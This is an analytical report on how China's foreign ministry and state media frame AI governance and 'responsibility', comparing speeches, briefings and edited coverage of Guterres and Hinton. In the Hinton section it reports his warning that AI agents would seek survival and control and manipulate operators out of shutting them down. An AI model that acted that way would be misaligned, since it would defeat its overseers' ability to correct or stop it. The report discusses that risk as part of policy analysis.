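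The ministry published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which came out of the World AI Conference that July. Safety is the tenth of its 13 points, after innovation, industry, infrastructure, open-source software, data, energy, standards and public services. The safety proposals are still fairly specific, and include risk assessments, a testing system and stricter management of riskier AI. The plan also calls for countries to share information about threats and prepare for emergencies, and for researchers to make models easier to interpret. It does not call for the red lines or compulsory evaluations that the scientists had requested in the same city that week.

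Oddly, the plan does not mention Xi or his Initiative, and it criticises nobody. This may be because other governments would find it easier to accept a text that did not give all the credit to China's leader. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, thanked "all countries" for contributing to the plan's adoption, which supports this explanation.

In an afternoon speech, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) called the Initiative a "blueprint" for global AI governance. He complained that "unilateralism, hegemonism and protectionism" were harming the international system, without naming the United States. He then promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang had proposed that morning, as China's response to calls from developing countries.

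Ma called China "a responsible major country and permanent member of the U.N. Security Council" in New York on 25 September 2025. He was speaking at the launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new UN forum, according to the ministry's text of the speech, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025).

He did not mention safety or the risk of AI systems going wrong in that speech. As evidence that China was responsible, he cited what it had offered other countries, including training courses and AI for health care, farming and disaster warnings. The dangers he named were political. He said AI could become "an instrument of hegemony" and governments could stretch the idea of national security too far, which is probably a reference to American export controls. "Responsible" in this speech means generous towards poorer countries and loyal to the UN.

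The ministry's summary of the speech, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025), kept his five principles but left out the sentence about a responsible major country. Its writer apparently did not consider that phrase the main point.

### How the ministry builds a statement

The ministry's officials usually describe a risk or challenge that all countries share, offer Xi's Initiative as the answer, name the UN as the main channel for agreeing on rules, and criticise countries that exclude others or seek confrontation. The table shows how often they did each of these. The entries for 2023 and for the briefings of June and September 2026 rely on news reports, which may have left something out.

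| Date and speaker | Shared risk | Xi's Initiative | United Nations | Criticism of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2023, spokesperson | Hard-to-predict risks | Presented | Place to discuss a new AI institution | Ideological lines, "exclusive groups" |
| 26 July 2025, Ma Zhaoxu | Unpredictable risks | Named | Main channel | Unilateralism, hegemonism, protectionism |
| 25 September 2025, Ma Zhaoxu | None apart from hegemony | Named | Main channel | Control by wealthy nations |
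| 5 June 2026, Mao Ning | A shared "challenge" | Named | Not mentioned | Rivalry between major countries |
| 17 July 2026, Lin Jian | Challenges to governance | Named | Framework for governance | None |
| 21 August 2026, Sun Xiaobo | Cyberattacks, misuse | Named | Main channel | Monopoly by a few countries or companies |
| 14 September 2026, Guo Jiakun | None | Not named | Not mentioned | Threat narratives, confrontation |
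| 15 September 2026, Guo Jiakun | Loss of control, misuse | Not named | Main channel | Only a remark that no country can act alone |
| 28 September 2026, Guo Jiakun | None | Not named | Main channel | None |

Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative appears in every prepared speech and in the June and July briefings. The ministry did not mention it in September 2026, when reporters asked about American proposals, but cited the UN in two of its three answers. Appealing to the UN is an easier way to persuade foreign governments, since most already belong to it and can agree without praising Xi.

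Sun Xiaobo, the ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, used all four elements at a meeting in Xi'an. In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (Sun, 2026), he also discussed safety more fully than his colleagues had. He mentioned reports that some models could attack critical infrastructure, and insisted that humans must always keep control of AI. He listed China's domestic measures, including rules for generative AI and a safety framework. But when he called China "a responsible major country" that "always delivers on its promises", his examples were the UN resolution, the plan for developing countries, a programme for applying AI in industry, and WAICO.

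These examples do not address the danger he had described, because wider access to AI does little to stop a model from attacking a power grid. In the ministry's defence, other parts of the Chinese government write the safety rules, and diplomats naturally talk about diplomacy. Governments that have few chips and engineers may also care more about access than about extreme risks. The ministry was still using "responsible major country" (负责任大国) in this sense in October 2026. Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎更多国家探讨人工智能能力建设合作路径* (万 and 董, 2026) quoted Guo Jiakun as saying that China, as such a country, was committed to providing international public goods in AI. Xinhua's English report, *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026), quoted Guo as calling AI a "litmus test" for global governance, much as Sun had in August.

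Translation makes it harder to judge whether the ministry has become more concerned about safety. Xinhua's English service reported in 2023 that the spokesperson called for "secure, reliable, controllable" AI, and in September 2026 that Guo called for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI. "Secure" and "safe" can both translate *anquan*, so the change in wording doesn't show that the ministry's concern has grown. Sun's warning about infrastructure and Guo's about loss of control are better evidence because they name specific dangers.

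#### The briefing of 17 July 2026, line by line

On the day the 2026 World AI Conference opened, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian answered two questions on AI. The ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026), shows that both came from Chinese state-owned outlets, the broadcaster CCTV and the Shanghai news site The Paper. The foreign reporters asked about other matters. The Paper asked why WAICO was significant and how it related to the UN's work on AI. Several countries had signed WAICO's founding agreement the day before.

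Lin began by saying that foreign minister Wang Yi had signed for China, 29 countries had joined as founding members, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had attended. Guterres's attendance suggested that the new organization was not a rival to the UN, since he would be unlikely to attend a rival's founding, but it did not settle how the two would divide the work.

Lin then turned to Xi's Initiative, saying that China "always acts on" it. This framed the new organisation as the product of a promise Xi had made three years earlier. He also quoted Xi as saying that WAICO was meant to "answer the call of the Global South" (developing countries), which framed China as responding to a request. China was also gaining the headquarters of an international organisation, but Lin did not present this as an advantage for China.

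Lin then said China was committed to advancing AI governance within the UN framework. He mentioned the capacity-building resolution, the Global Digital Compact (a UN agreement on technology) and the UN's development goals. He did not say whether WAICO would report to a UN body, share staff with one or leave certain subjects to it. Ma had been slightly clearer a year earlier, when he said WAICO would "complement" the UN and its agencies.

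Lin then described WAICO as an example of Xi's "community with a shared future for humanity" and his Global Governance Initiative. Near the end, he turned to its practical purpose, saying that members would coordinate their AI strategies, rules and technical standards. This may matter more than the rest of the answer, because Chinese officials see standards as a source of discourse power. He mentioned safety only in the last few words, saying AI should be "a force for good, safety, and fairness".

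Lin had said more about risk in his answer to CCTV, where he reported that Xi wanted to "strengthen risk-awareness" and keep AI "secure and controllable". He also repeated Xi's description of China as a responsible major country and made promises that, unlike most of the ministry's claims about AI, can be checked: 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, six regional centres, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

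He did not blame any bloc or rival in either answer, because the questions on AI had not mentioned one. He was willing to criticise the US at the same briefing, where he accused it of "vilifying China" over election interference. At Mao Ning's briefing on 5 June, by contrast, a reporter asked about Western media claims that China and the US were now rivals in a global AI race, and whether this would deepen confrontation between blocs (Zhao, 2026, *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*).

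Mao answered that AI should not become an arena for such confrontation, and offered the Initiative, the Shanghai conference and WAICO as alternatives. Xinhua published two English versions of her remarks that day. *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026), published in the afternoon, describes AI as "a new challenge" that humanity must face together. *AI not owned by major countries, still less dominated by contest* (2026), published five hours later, describes it as "a new frontier for all humanity". A reader looking for signs of Chinese concern about AI would find one only in the afternoon version.

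### Which documents the ministry cites

Ministry officials did not cite any of the scientists' joint statements in the Action Plan, Ma's two speeches, Sun's speech or Lin's answers of July 2026. Xinhua's reports of the June and September briefings do not mention the statements either. The ministry answers reporters' questions on most working days, so officials could have mentioned them elsewhere, but the statements are not a regular part of its message.

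The documents that officials do cite come from governments and international bodies. Ma named the Global Digital Compact, the UN resolution and a statement on AI by the leaders of the BRICS group of emerging economies. The Action Plan refers to several UN agreements and to the main international standards bodies. It also supports a new UN scientific panel on AI and encourages think tanks and forums to keep researchers in touch. The ministry is therefore willing to associate itself with scientists, at least when governments have appointed them or when it can praise scientific exchange in general.

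The timing makes the omission more noticeable. Ma spoke in Shanghai the day after the scientists finished meeting there. Sun warned about attacks on infrastructure four months after the London statement, which concerned the same danger. Either man could have said that leading Chinese and Western scientists agreed with him.

In these texts the ministry, like state media, built China's image on official proposals and documents instead of the scientists' statements. Not too much should be read into this, since diplomats prefer texts that governments have approved because they can hold other governments to them. The ministry may have absorbed some of the scientists' ideas without giving credit, but there is no way to tell from its speeches.

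### "Fear-mongering" and "getting out of control"

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the development of their most advanced models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed. Amodei also wanted the US to stay ahead of China. He warned that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger" to the US and the world, as quoted in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). But he also wrote that a global slowdown would require China's cooperation.

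Guo Jiakun responded on Monday. Under the English headline *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), Xinhua reported that he was speaking after heads of leading laboratories had called for a slowdown, and that Amodei had done so amid fears of misuse. Xinhua did not mention what Amodei had written about China. An English reader would naturally conclude that the Chinese government considered warnings about AI to be fear-mongering.

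Xinhua's Chinese report, *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (吴 and 曹, 2026), gives a different impression. It includes both parts of the question: the call for a slowdown, and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American national security. Guo's phrase in Chinese was 散播各种威胁叙事, literally "spreading threat narratives of all kinds". Chinese officials have long complained about foreigners who describe China as a threat, so a Chinese reader would probably take him to mean Amodei's remarks about China. The state broadcaster's account, which Yicai carried in *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026), mentions only the part of the question about Amodei's claim.

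On Tuesday a reporter asked Guo to explain his answer and to say how China assessed risks such as the use of AI to make biological weapons. He began neutrally, saying that China had "noted" what people in the American AI industry had said (邵 and 吴, 2026, *外交部：人工智能发展和治理需要践行真正的多边主义*, in Chinese). He then argued that faster progress in AI made safeguards more urgent. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) describes these safeguards as meant to stop AI from "getting out of control". Guo also said that Chinese authorities had released version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework the day before.

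The different questions explain most of the contrast between Guo's two answers. On Monday the reporter quoted an American who called China's progress dangerous, and Guo defended China. On Tuesday the reporter asked about the technology's dangers, and Guo acknowledged them. The release of the framework supports this explanation, since the government would be unlikely to publish a new list of AI risks on the same day it decided to dismiss them. The English translation also made the contrast look larger than it was in Chinese.

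A deliberate correction is also possible. Foreign media had reported Monday's answer widely, and Tuesday's question gave Guo a chance to sound more careful. The ministry may have welcomed the question or even arranged it, but neither Xinhua report identifies the reporter. In either case, Guo was repeating a position Xi had already taken. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by an American AI safety institute, quotes Xi calling in July for measures "to forestall loss of control".

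The approaching summit probably also affected the tone. Trump and Xi planned to meet on 24 September and were expected to discuss AI. In April, Guo had called American accusations about intellectual property "utterly groundless", and Xinhua headlined its report *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). In September he named neither Amodei nor the US government. However, an executive's essay is a smaller provocation than an accusation from Washington, so the milder language is only weak evidence that the summit influenced his response.

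A less flattering explanation is that Chinese officials may object less to frightening predictions about AI than to predictions in which China is the villain, a habit that American officials and executives share. In March 2026, defence ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin criticised American military use of AI by saying that the future shown in the film *The Terminator* could come true, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reported that he also warned of "technological runaway". The foreign ministry did not call these warnings fear-mongering.

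Guo never said whether China would support a slowdown. He said on Tuesday that no single country or company could solve the problem. That might mean that China rejected a plan led by American companies, or that it would consider one agreed at the UN. He also avoided the question about biological weapons, and spoke only of "abuse and misuse". China had reason to dislike Amodei's proposals as a package, because a slowdown combined with tighter chip controls could leave it permanently behind. It could object for that reason whether or not it was really concerned about AI.

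The Associated Press gave foreign readers a better account of Monday's exchange than Xinhua's English service did. Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) described the reply as a response to Amodei's warnings about China, and added that Chinese leaders had themselves warned about AI. Xinhua left out the part of the question that would have helped China look responsible.

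### The China-US AI Dialogue

When the US and China met in Geneva in 2024 to talk about AI, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the US to lift export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The talks produced little. When Trump visited China in May 2026, the two presidents agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, wrote that this promised to end a two-year freeze in direct engagement on AI safety.

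The US and China described the purpose of their AI dialogue differently. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Guo said the dialogue should help AI contribute to "the progress of human civilization". Mistrust remained high through the summer. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* mentions an opinion article in Chinese state media claiming that the US had confused AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. By 21 September the two teams were at least discussing AI during trade talks, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

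A week later, a foreign reporter questioned Guo about the summit, and the Russian state agency Sputnik printed the question at length in *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). The reporter said the summit had produced agreement on a dialogue mechanism, including a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to the reporter, China had always favoured a broad, multilateral approach with ethical guidelines and human control, while the US preferred narrower arrangements on safety and early warning, and the new mechanism looked more like the American approach. The reporter asked whether China was changing its position and whether two countries could provide a framework for the whole world.

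Guo said China took part in AI governance constructively and responsibly, and that the UN should be the main channel. He added that China was willing to keep talking to the US through the dialogue, which he called a pathway to AI "for good and for all" and part of a stable relationship between the two countries. He did not say whether China's position had changed. He also did not mention the incident channel, the part of the agreement closest to the scientists' concerns, in any of the reports.

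State outlets chose different parts of this answer for their headlines. Global Times emphasised China's attitude in *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), though it also reported the question about a change in China's stance. Xinhua emphasised cooperation with Washington in *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), and reported the question only as whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for the world.

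On 16 November, the ministry returned to the language it had used in 2023. The US and nine other countries had signed a declaration on AI, and a reporter asked whether it would affect the next meeting between Trump and Xi. Mao Ning replied that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed and exclusive circles, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). She then said the two governments were in contact about the meeting. The ministry has not called dialogue between China and the US an exclusive circle, although it includes fewer countries than the declaration.

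## Foreign guests and scientists quoted in support of China

Chinese officials and state journalists rarely cite the scientists' joint statements, but they often quote individual foreigners. Praise from a foreign president or a Nobel laureate carries more weight than a Chinese official's, because the foreigner seems to have less reason to flatter China. Individual guests are also easier to quote, because a speech nearly always contains a friendly sentence that can stand alone, while an editor who reports a joint statement has to decide what to do with its demands.

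### How an endorsement is put together

The foreigners quoted are usually invited guests. WAIC brings well-known foreigners to Shanghai every July, and Chinese reporters collect their reactions to the leader's speech. The articles often have headlines about an "enthusiastic response" (热烈反响). Editors choose whom and what to quote, and the writer adds linking text that interprets the quotations for readers.

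The text introducing a quotation can add praise that the quotation lacks. In its round-up of reactions to Xi Jinping's speech at the 2026 conference, Xinhua mentions the founding of WAICO and then says, in its own words, that Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, "highly appreciates this". The quotation that follows is about how deeply AI is changing people's lives and the need for emerging economies to take part in developing and governing it, and does not mention China or WAICO. Xinhua had some basis for the claim, because it had reported the evening before that Anutin thanked China for proposing the organisation.

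The party has long enlisted foreign voices, as the case of Israel Epstein and *China Reconstructs* shows. Anne-Marie Brady's *Making the Foreign Serve China* (2003) describes how the party developed a bureaucracy to manage foreigners, known as *waishi* (外事, "foreign affairs"). Its officials looked after foreign visitors and residents and cultivated those who might be useful as friends of China. *Singing from the CCP's Songsheet* (2023), by Fergus Ryan and colleagues at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, examines a newer version of this practice, in which foreign influencers on Chinese social media make videos that support official messages.

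Neither work is about AI, and the guests in Shanghai differ from most of the people those works describe. An influencer in Beijing may depend on Chinese platforms for a living, but a UN secretary-general or a Nobel laureate does not. That independence makes their praise more valuable. It also gives the host less control over what they say on stage, though the host can still edit their remarks afterwards.

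A city that wants AI researchers and companies has reasons besides propaganda to host famous scientists, and would do so even if no newspaper reported the meetings. On 18 July 2026, Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, met Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner who had come for that year's conference. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Recap* (2026), Chen urged Sutton to bring his research closer to the city's strengths in talent and innovation.

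### Guterres in Shanghai, July 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke at the opening of WAIC on 17 July 2026 and met Xi and foreign minister Wang Yi the same day. Xi gave the keynote, and DigiChina's *Forum* called that year's conference a crucial venue for promoting a Chinese alternative for global AI development.

Guterres praised China generously in a public speech. In the UN's text, *Secretary-General* (Guterres, 2026), he called Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative "a very strong message of Chinese commitment and leadership" and described WAICO as its natural development. He said China's open-source strategy was "an enormous global success". He also asked other governments to copy the countries, "mainly China", that make data centres use more renewable power every year. An automatic transcript of the speech as he gave it matches the published text almost word for word and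 contains no added praise.

Some of this was courtesy to a host. Guterres had congratulated India on its leadership in organising an AI summit in New Delhi earlier in the year, according to the UN (2026). He also said there that a handful of countries could not decide the future of AI. That point, which he repeated in Shanghai, sounded much like the Chinese foreign ministry's criticism of exclusive groups, but it was a regular part of his own message. His remarks about open-source models and data centres went beyond courtesy because they singled out particular Chinese policies.

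He also warned that AI could become one of humanity's greatest risks and could widen the gap between rich and poor countries when a third of humanity is still offline. He said human rights must be protected, people must keep control of every life-and-death decision, and nobody should give a child an AI system before it has been proven safe. He wanted the big AI companies to disclose how much energy, water and land they use. He did not name China in any of these remarks, though a Chinese editor would find the sentence on human rights the most awkward.

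Xinhua's report that evening covered the speeches of four foreign guests. It kept Guterres's sentence about risk but left out all his remarks on safety, including those on human rights and children, perhaps for lack of space. An omission by the state broadcaster CCTV is harder to explain. It appears in 央视新闻's *独家视频丨古特雷斯：人工智能可以成为21世纪人类最大机遇 感谢中方促成本次盛会* (2026), a video item with a text of his remarks. Guterres had said in one sentence that AI could be humanity's greatest opportunity this century, and in the next that it could become one of its greatest risks. CCTV's text leaves out the second sentence and goes from the first straight to the conference theme, inside a single pair of quotation marks, without marking the gap. The headline mentions only the opportunity and his thanks to China.

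Two days later, the business outlet Yicai gave Chinese readers a fuller account that included his concerns about risk, inequality and the concentration of computing power. It also described him turning over a sheet of paper to test whether a robot would notice, then joking that he would buy four.

UN editors, by contrast, left out some of Guterres's praise for China. UN News' *Guterres* began with the danger of inequality and kept his warnings about human rights and children, but omitted his praise for Xi's Initiative and for Chinese open-source models. The extracts in the UN's *CHINA / AI CONFERENCE GUTERRES* (2026), a video for broadcasters, omit the same praise but include his thanks to China for hosting. All news organisations cut speeches, but anyone who relied on the UN's coverage would have underestimated how much Guterres said in China's favour.

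| Point in Guterres's speech | UN News | Xinhua, 17 July | CCTV | Xinhua round-up, 18 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could become one of humanity's greatest risks | Kept | Kept | Left out | Left out |
| AI could widen inequality | Kept | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Human rights must be protected | Kept | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| People must control life-and-death decisions | Kept | Left out | Left out | Left out |
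| No AI for children until proven safe | Kept | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Xi's 2023 Initiative showed commitment and leadership | Left out | Kept | Kept in part | Left out |
| China's open-source strategy is a success | Left out | Kept | Left out | Left out |

Xinhua reported Guterres's "commitment and leadership" as 领导力和责任担当 ("leadership and sense of responsibility"). CCTV shortened it to 担当 (a willingness to take on responsibility). Both Chinese versions are more specific than "commitment" and closer to the official description of China as a responsible major country. An interpreter at the conference may have chosen this wording before any editor saw it.

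#### The private meetings

The UN and China published very different accounts of Guterres's meeting with Xi. In the UN's *CHINA / GUTERRES XI JINPING* (2026), a short text that accompanies video footage, Guterres thanks Xi for China's "valuable support to the United Nations". The two men discuss multilateralism, the reform of international institutions, AI and climate change.

*President Xi Jinping Meets with United Nations Secretary General António Guterres* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is much warmer than the UN's account, which contains none of the phrases quoted here. In it, Guterres credits Xi's "strong leadership", says that China is "setting an example for the world", and calls its work on development, climate and AI "truly admirable". He also promises that the UN will resist "unilateralism, protectionism, and domineering and bullying practices", which are Chinese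 diplomats' usual terms for American conduct.

The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the other meeting, *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026), reports that Guterres "fully endorses" the proposals in Xi's speech and found them "highly consistent" with the UN's goals and philosophy. It also reports that he called for a balance between peace, development and human rights. Xinhua's shorter report omitted that call and placed his endorsement next to one from Maxim Oreshkin, a senior aide to Russia's president, who said Xi's speech had global significance.

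Guterres may have said all of this in private. UN readouts are usually brief, and the UN's *Readout of the Secretary-General's meeting with H.E. Mr. Li Qiang* (2025) has only three sentences. But they sometimes record praise, as when the UN (2019) reported that Guterres had thanked Xi at a meeting that year for China's leadership on development goals. UN officials could therefore have included the warmer words of 2026 if he had spoken them, but the omission is weak evidence that he didn't. Alternatively, a Chinese note-taker may have turned polite agreement into the ministry's own vocabulary. The UN would have little to gain from publicly disputing the ministry's readout, since China is a permanent member of the Security Council and one of the UN's largest funders.

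#### "Responsible major country"

At the end of its round-up on the evening of 18 July, Xinhua reports Guterres as saying that Xi's proposals are highly consistent with the UN's strategic goals and philosophy and fully show China's sense of responsibility as a responsible major country (充分展现了中国负责任大国的担当). It then quotes him calling for AI to serve human dignity, opportunity and sustainable development.

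The first part of this comes from the meeting with Wang and repeats the wording of the Chinese readout, which the Beijing News had published the day before. The closing quotation is a loose version of the last lines of Guterres's public speech. The round-up also attributes to him the words "responsible major country", which are not in the Wang readout, the UN's text of the speech, the UN's account of his meeting with Xi, or the Chinese text of the ministry's readout of that meeting. Nothing in the round-up shows readers that it combines remarks from a private meeting with lines from a public speech.

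The sentence in the round-up is most likely based on Guterres's compliment to the 2023 Initiative. Xinhua had already translated that compliment as 充分彰显了中国的领导力和责任担当, which has almost the same structure. If the writer was rewording it, they replaced "commitment and leadership" with the official phrase and applied praise for a 2023 document to the speech Xi had just given. Guterres may instead have used the phrase in a conversation that neither side published. Xinhua did not put the words in quotation marks, so it was presenting them as a paraphrase.

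The phrase appears twice more in the article. The writer first attributes it to the participants, without naming any, and then Huo Fupeng, an official at China's state planning agency, uses it about Xi. Guterres comes last, so the head of the UN appears to confirm what a Chinese official has already said.

Xinhua does not always leave out Guterres's warnings. On 16 September, it reported from New York that he was calling for guardrails on AI and had said more and more developers were warning that the technology was moving faster than people's understanding of its risks. This was two days after the foreign ministry complained about "threat narratives". The omissions in July probably had more to do with the occasion, when journalists were looking for praise of the leader's speech rather than warnings from guests.

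### Who speaks in the round-up

Xinhua's round-up quotes or paraphrases 14 named people, of whom six are Chinese and eight are foreigners or UN officials. The Chinese military's news site carried a CCTV item on reactions to the same speech. That item quotes seven people, all foreigners or officials of international bodies. The table counts only what each person says in the article.

| | Xinhua round-up | CCTV reactions |
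|---|---|---|
| People quoted | 14 | 7 |
| Chinese | 6 | 0 |
| Foreign heads of state or government | 3 | 0 |
| Other foreign government officials | 2 | 3 |
| Officials of the UN and its agencies | 2 | 1 |
| Foreign company heads | 1 | 0 |
| Foreign scientists | 0 | 3 |
| Mention loss of control | 0 | 0 |
| Criticise China | 0 | 0 |

The foreign leaders quoted in the Xinhua article are the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand. The article also quotes a Sri Lankan deputy minister, an adviser to Croatia's president, and two UN officials, Guterres and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technology. The one company head is Alex Zhavoronkov of Insilico, which uses AI to develop drugs. The article quotes nobody from the United States government or a leading American AI laboratory.

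Every scientist in the article works in government or at a Chinese state institution. They are Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whom Xinhua introduces instead as an expert on a UN advisory body. Xue says that AI's "double-edged sword" effect is becoming more obvious, and credits Xi with pointing out the way forward. According to Concordia AI, Xue had signed the scientists' Shanghai statement, which called for red lines, the year before, but Xinhua does not mention this.

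Only Xue and three others among the 14 refer to safety or risk. Zhou talks about a "safety bottom line" and AI that is safe and controllable, the Sri Lankan minister wants development in a safe environment, and Gill mentions the ability to respond to risks. The only person in the article who raises loss of control (失控) is Xi, in the writer's summary of his speech. Xinhua therefore did tell readers about the danger, but presented it as something Xi had already thought of, and the guests as people who agreed with him.

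CCTV quoted three foreign scientists. Gilles Brassard of the Université de Montréal had just won the Turing Award, and Omar Yaghi had won the 2025 Nobel Prize in chemistry. Neither is known for work on AI safety. Brassard agreed that AI should be open to everyone who needs it, and said China could set an example in supporting basic research. Yaghi called Xi's proposal for international cooperation far-sighted and urged scientists in every field to help build AI models. The third scientist, Max Mühlhäuser of the Technical University of Darmstadt, praised Chinese industry, saying that AI development was spread more widely across China than across the United States. The headline presents his remark as a response to Xi's speech, but he did not comment on the speech.

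The lack of criticism is unsurprising in articles of this type and does not show that every guest approved of Chinese policy. Some guests had an obvious interest in being friendly. Kazakhstan and Cambodia had signed WAICO's founding agreement the day before the conference opened, and Venezuela's representative told CCTV that Chinese AI was already helping her country. A fair test of foreign opinion would include people the organisers had not invited. Both articles are in Chinese, so their main audience was at home, where foreign admirers may strengthen the leadership's standing whether or not anyone abroad reads about them.

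### Hinton in Shanghai, July 2025

Geoffrey Hinton posed a different problem for Chinese editors because his message was a warning. He came to Shanghai in July 2025 on what Concordia AI thought was his first visit to China. He signed the scientists' joint statement, met several officials, and gave a keynote at WAIC on 26 July.

*'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025), published by Yicai, is the fullest English account of Hinton's remarks from a Chinese outlet. Hinton argued that AI agents will want to survive and gain more control because both help them reach the goals people give them. He said people will not be able to switch off a system much cleverer than they are, because it will talk its operators out of it, much as an adult can manipulate a three-year-old. He compared humanity to someone raising a tiger cub, who can either get rid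 of it or train it not to attack. People cannot get rid of AI, he argued, so they have to learn how to train it.

He also thought rival countries could work together on this, because teaching an AI not to want control may be fairly separate from making it more intelligent. A government could then share what it learned about the first without giving away its lead in the second.

China Daily kept the main warning but gave it little prominence. Wang (2025), in *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference*, put Hinton after the Chinese premier and a French envoy, under a headline about prize-winners in the audience. Wang reported Hinton's comparison of AI to a cub that could become dangerous when it grew up, and his expectation that countries would cooperate on keeping AI under human control. Wang also quoted his point about the two kinds of training. The article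 left out his reasons for thinking people could not turn such a system off, so the danger sounded milder and vaguer than it did in the speech. The article's next paragraphs covered the size of the conference and China's latest contributions to AI governance.

Yicai put the takeover in its headline. Jin and Qian added that Hinton had earlier given AI a 10 to 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction within three decades. Sixth Tone, an English-language site under Shanghai's state-owned newspaper group, also reported his remark that keeping a tiger was generally a bad idea. According to Pandaily's *AI 'Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025), the warnings spread quickly on Chinese social media. Reporters there summed them up with the idiom 养虎为患 (to raise a tiger and bring trouble on oneself).

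Pandaily, a technology site, did more than China Daily to connect Hinton with Chinese policy. It wrote that his appeals "align with broader AI governance initiatives launched at WAIC", and listed the official action plan and a new governance centre. Hinton endorsed neither in the remarks it reported. A commercial writer can make this connection without being told to, since it is a natural way to tie together a report on a long conference.

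Hinton's warnings appeared in their weakest form in official readouts. Chen Jining received him together with Andrew Yao, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft. Concordia AI reported that the readout attributed to the foreign guests a joint opinion that progress "must be balanced with safety". It thus presented Hinton, who had compared AI to a tiger, and Schmidt as holding the same view. The Shanghai Municipal Government gave more space to Chen, who called AI a strategic priority for the city. The readout of Hinton's meeting with Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, conveyed his views better. It recorded him as saying that AI "poses multiple safety risks and must remain under human control", but did not mention a takeover or extinction.

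Chinese coverage included Hinton's warnings, and some outlets made them the main news. One reason is that they did not conflict with official policy. The premier, Li Qiang, had said at the same conference that people should always control AI. Hinton's call for cooperation also suited a government that was proposing a new international organisation that day. His speech, as Yicai and China Daily reported it, did not ask China to accept foreign inspections or slow down its companies. Chinese outlets had more difficulty with demands of that sort. Huanqiu's report on the joint statement, for example, left out compulsory evaluations and verifiable red lines.

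### Why the guests came

Hinton told Yicai that countries cooperate when their interests align, and that no government wants AI to take over, so any country that found a way to prevent it would gladly tell the others. He suggested that each country do its own research on making AI benevolent and share the results. On this view, it makes little sense to stay away from China, because Chinese researchers might find the answer and Chinese companies might build the system that needs it.

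The visit gave Hinton access that few foreign scientists have. Chen Jining is a member of the Politburo, the party's group of 24 senior leaders, and Concordia AI thought Hinton had probably raised loss of control with the officials he met. In return, his hosts could show that a Nobel laureate took their conference seriously. Critics can fairly object that such visits are certain to give the hosts prestige but may not influence policy. Still, the exchange was not a bad one by Hinton's own standards, because he spoke about his main subject.

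Guterres used the speech for a more practical purpose, asking governments to support a UN network for AI training and research in developing countries and a planned Global Fund for AI. China had already nominated a centre for the network. Publicly thanking a large donor is a normal part of raising support, and it would have been hard to ask for China's help while refusing its invitation. However, the main Chinese reports of his speech did not include what he said about human rights and children.

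Hinton also praised China outside Chinese media. According to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, he told the Financial Times that many Chinese officials understood the threat to humanity better than American officials did. He mentioned being invited to Shanghai to discuss the danger, and approved of the engineering backgrounds of China's leaders. In December 2025, in an interview with Hejuan Zhao (2025) for the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, he still warned about an AI takeover and said that China educated far more people in science and technology. His comments to the Financial Times were the stronger endorsement of the Chinese government, and no Chinese editor selected them.

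## Image-building or policy: testing the claim of responsibility

Hinton thought that many Chinese officials understood the threat from AI, but outside observers disagree about how much the Chinese government has done about it. Some think it talks about AI safety mainly to reassure foreigners, while its rules at home protect the Communist Party from awkward answers by chatbots. Others think China's leaders have become worried about the most advanced systems and have begun to change policy.

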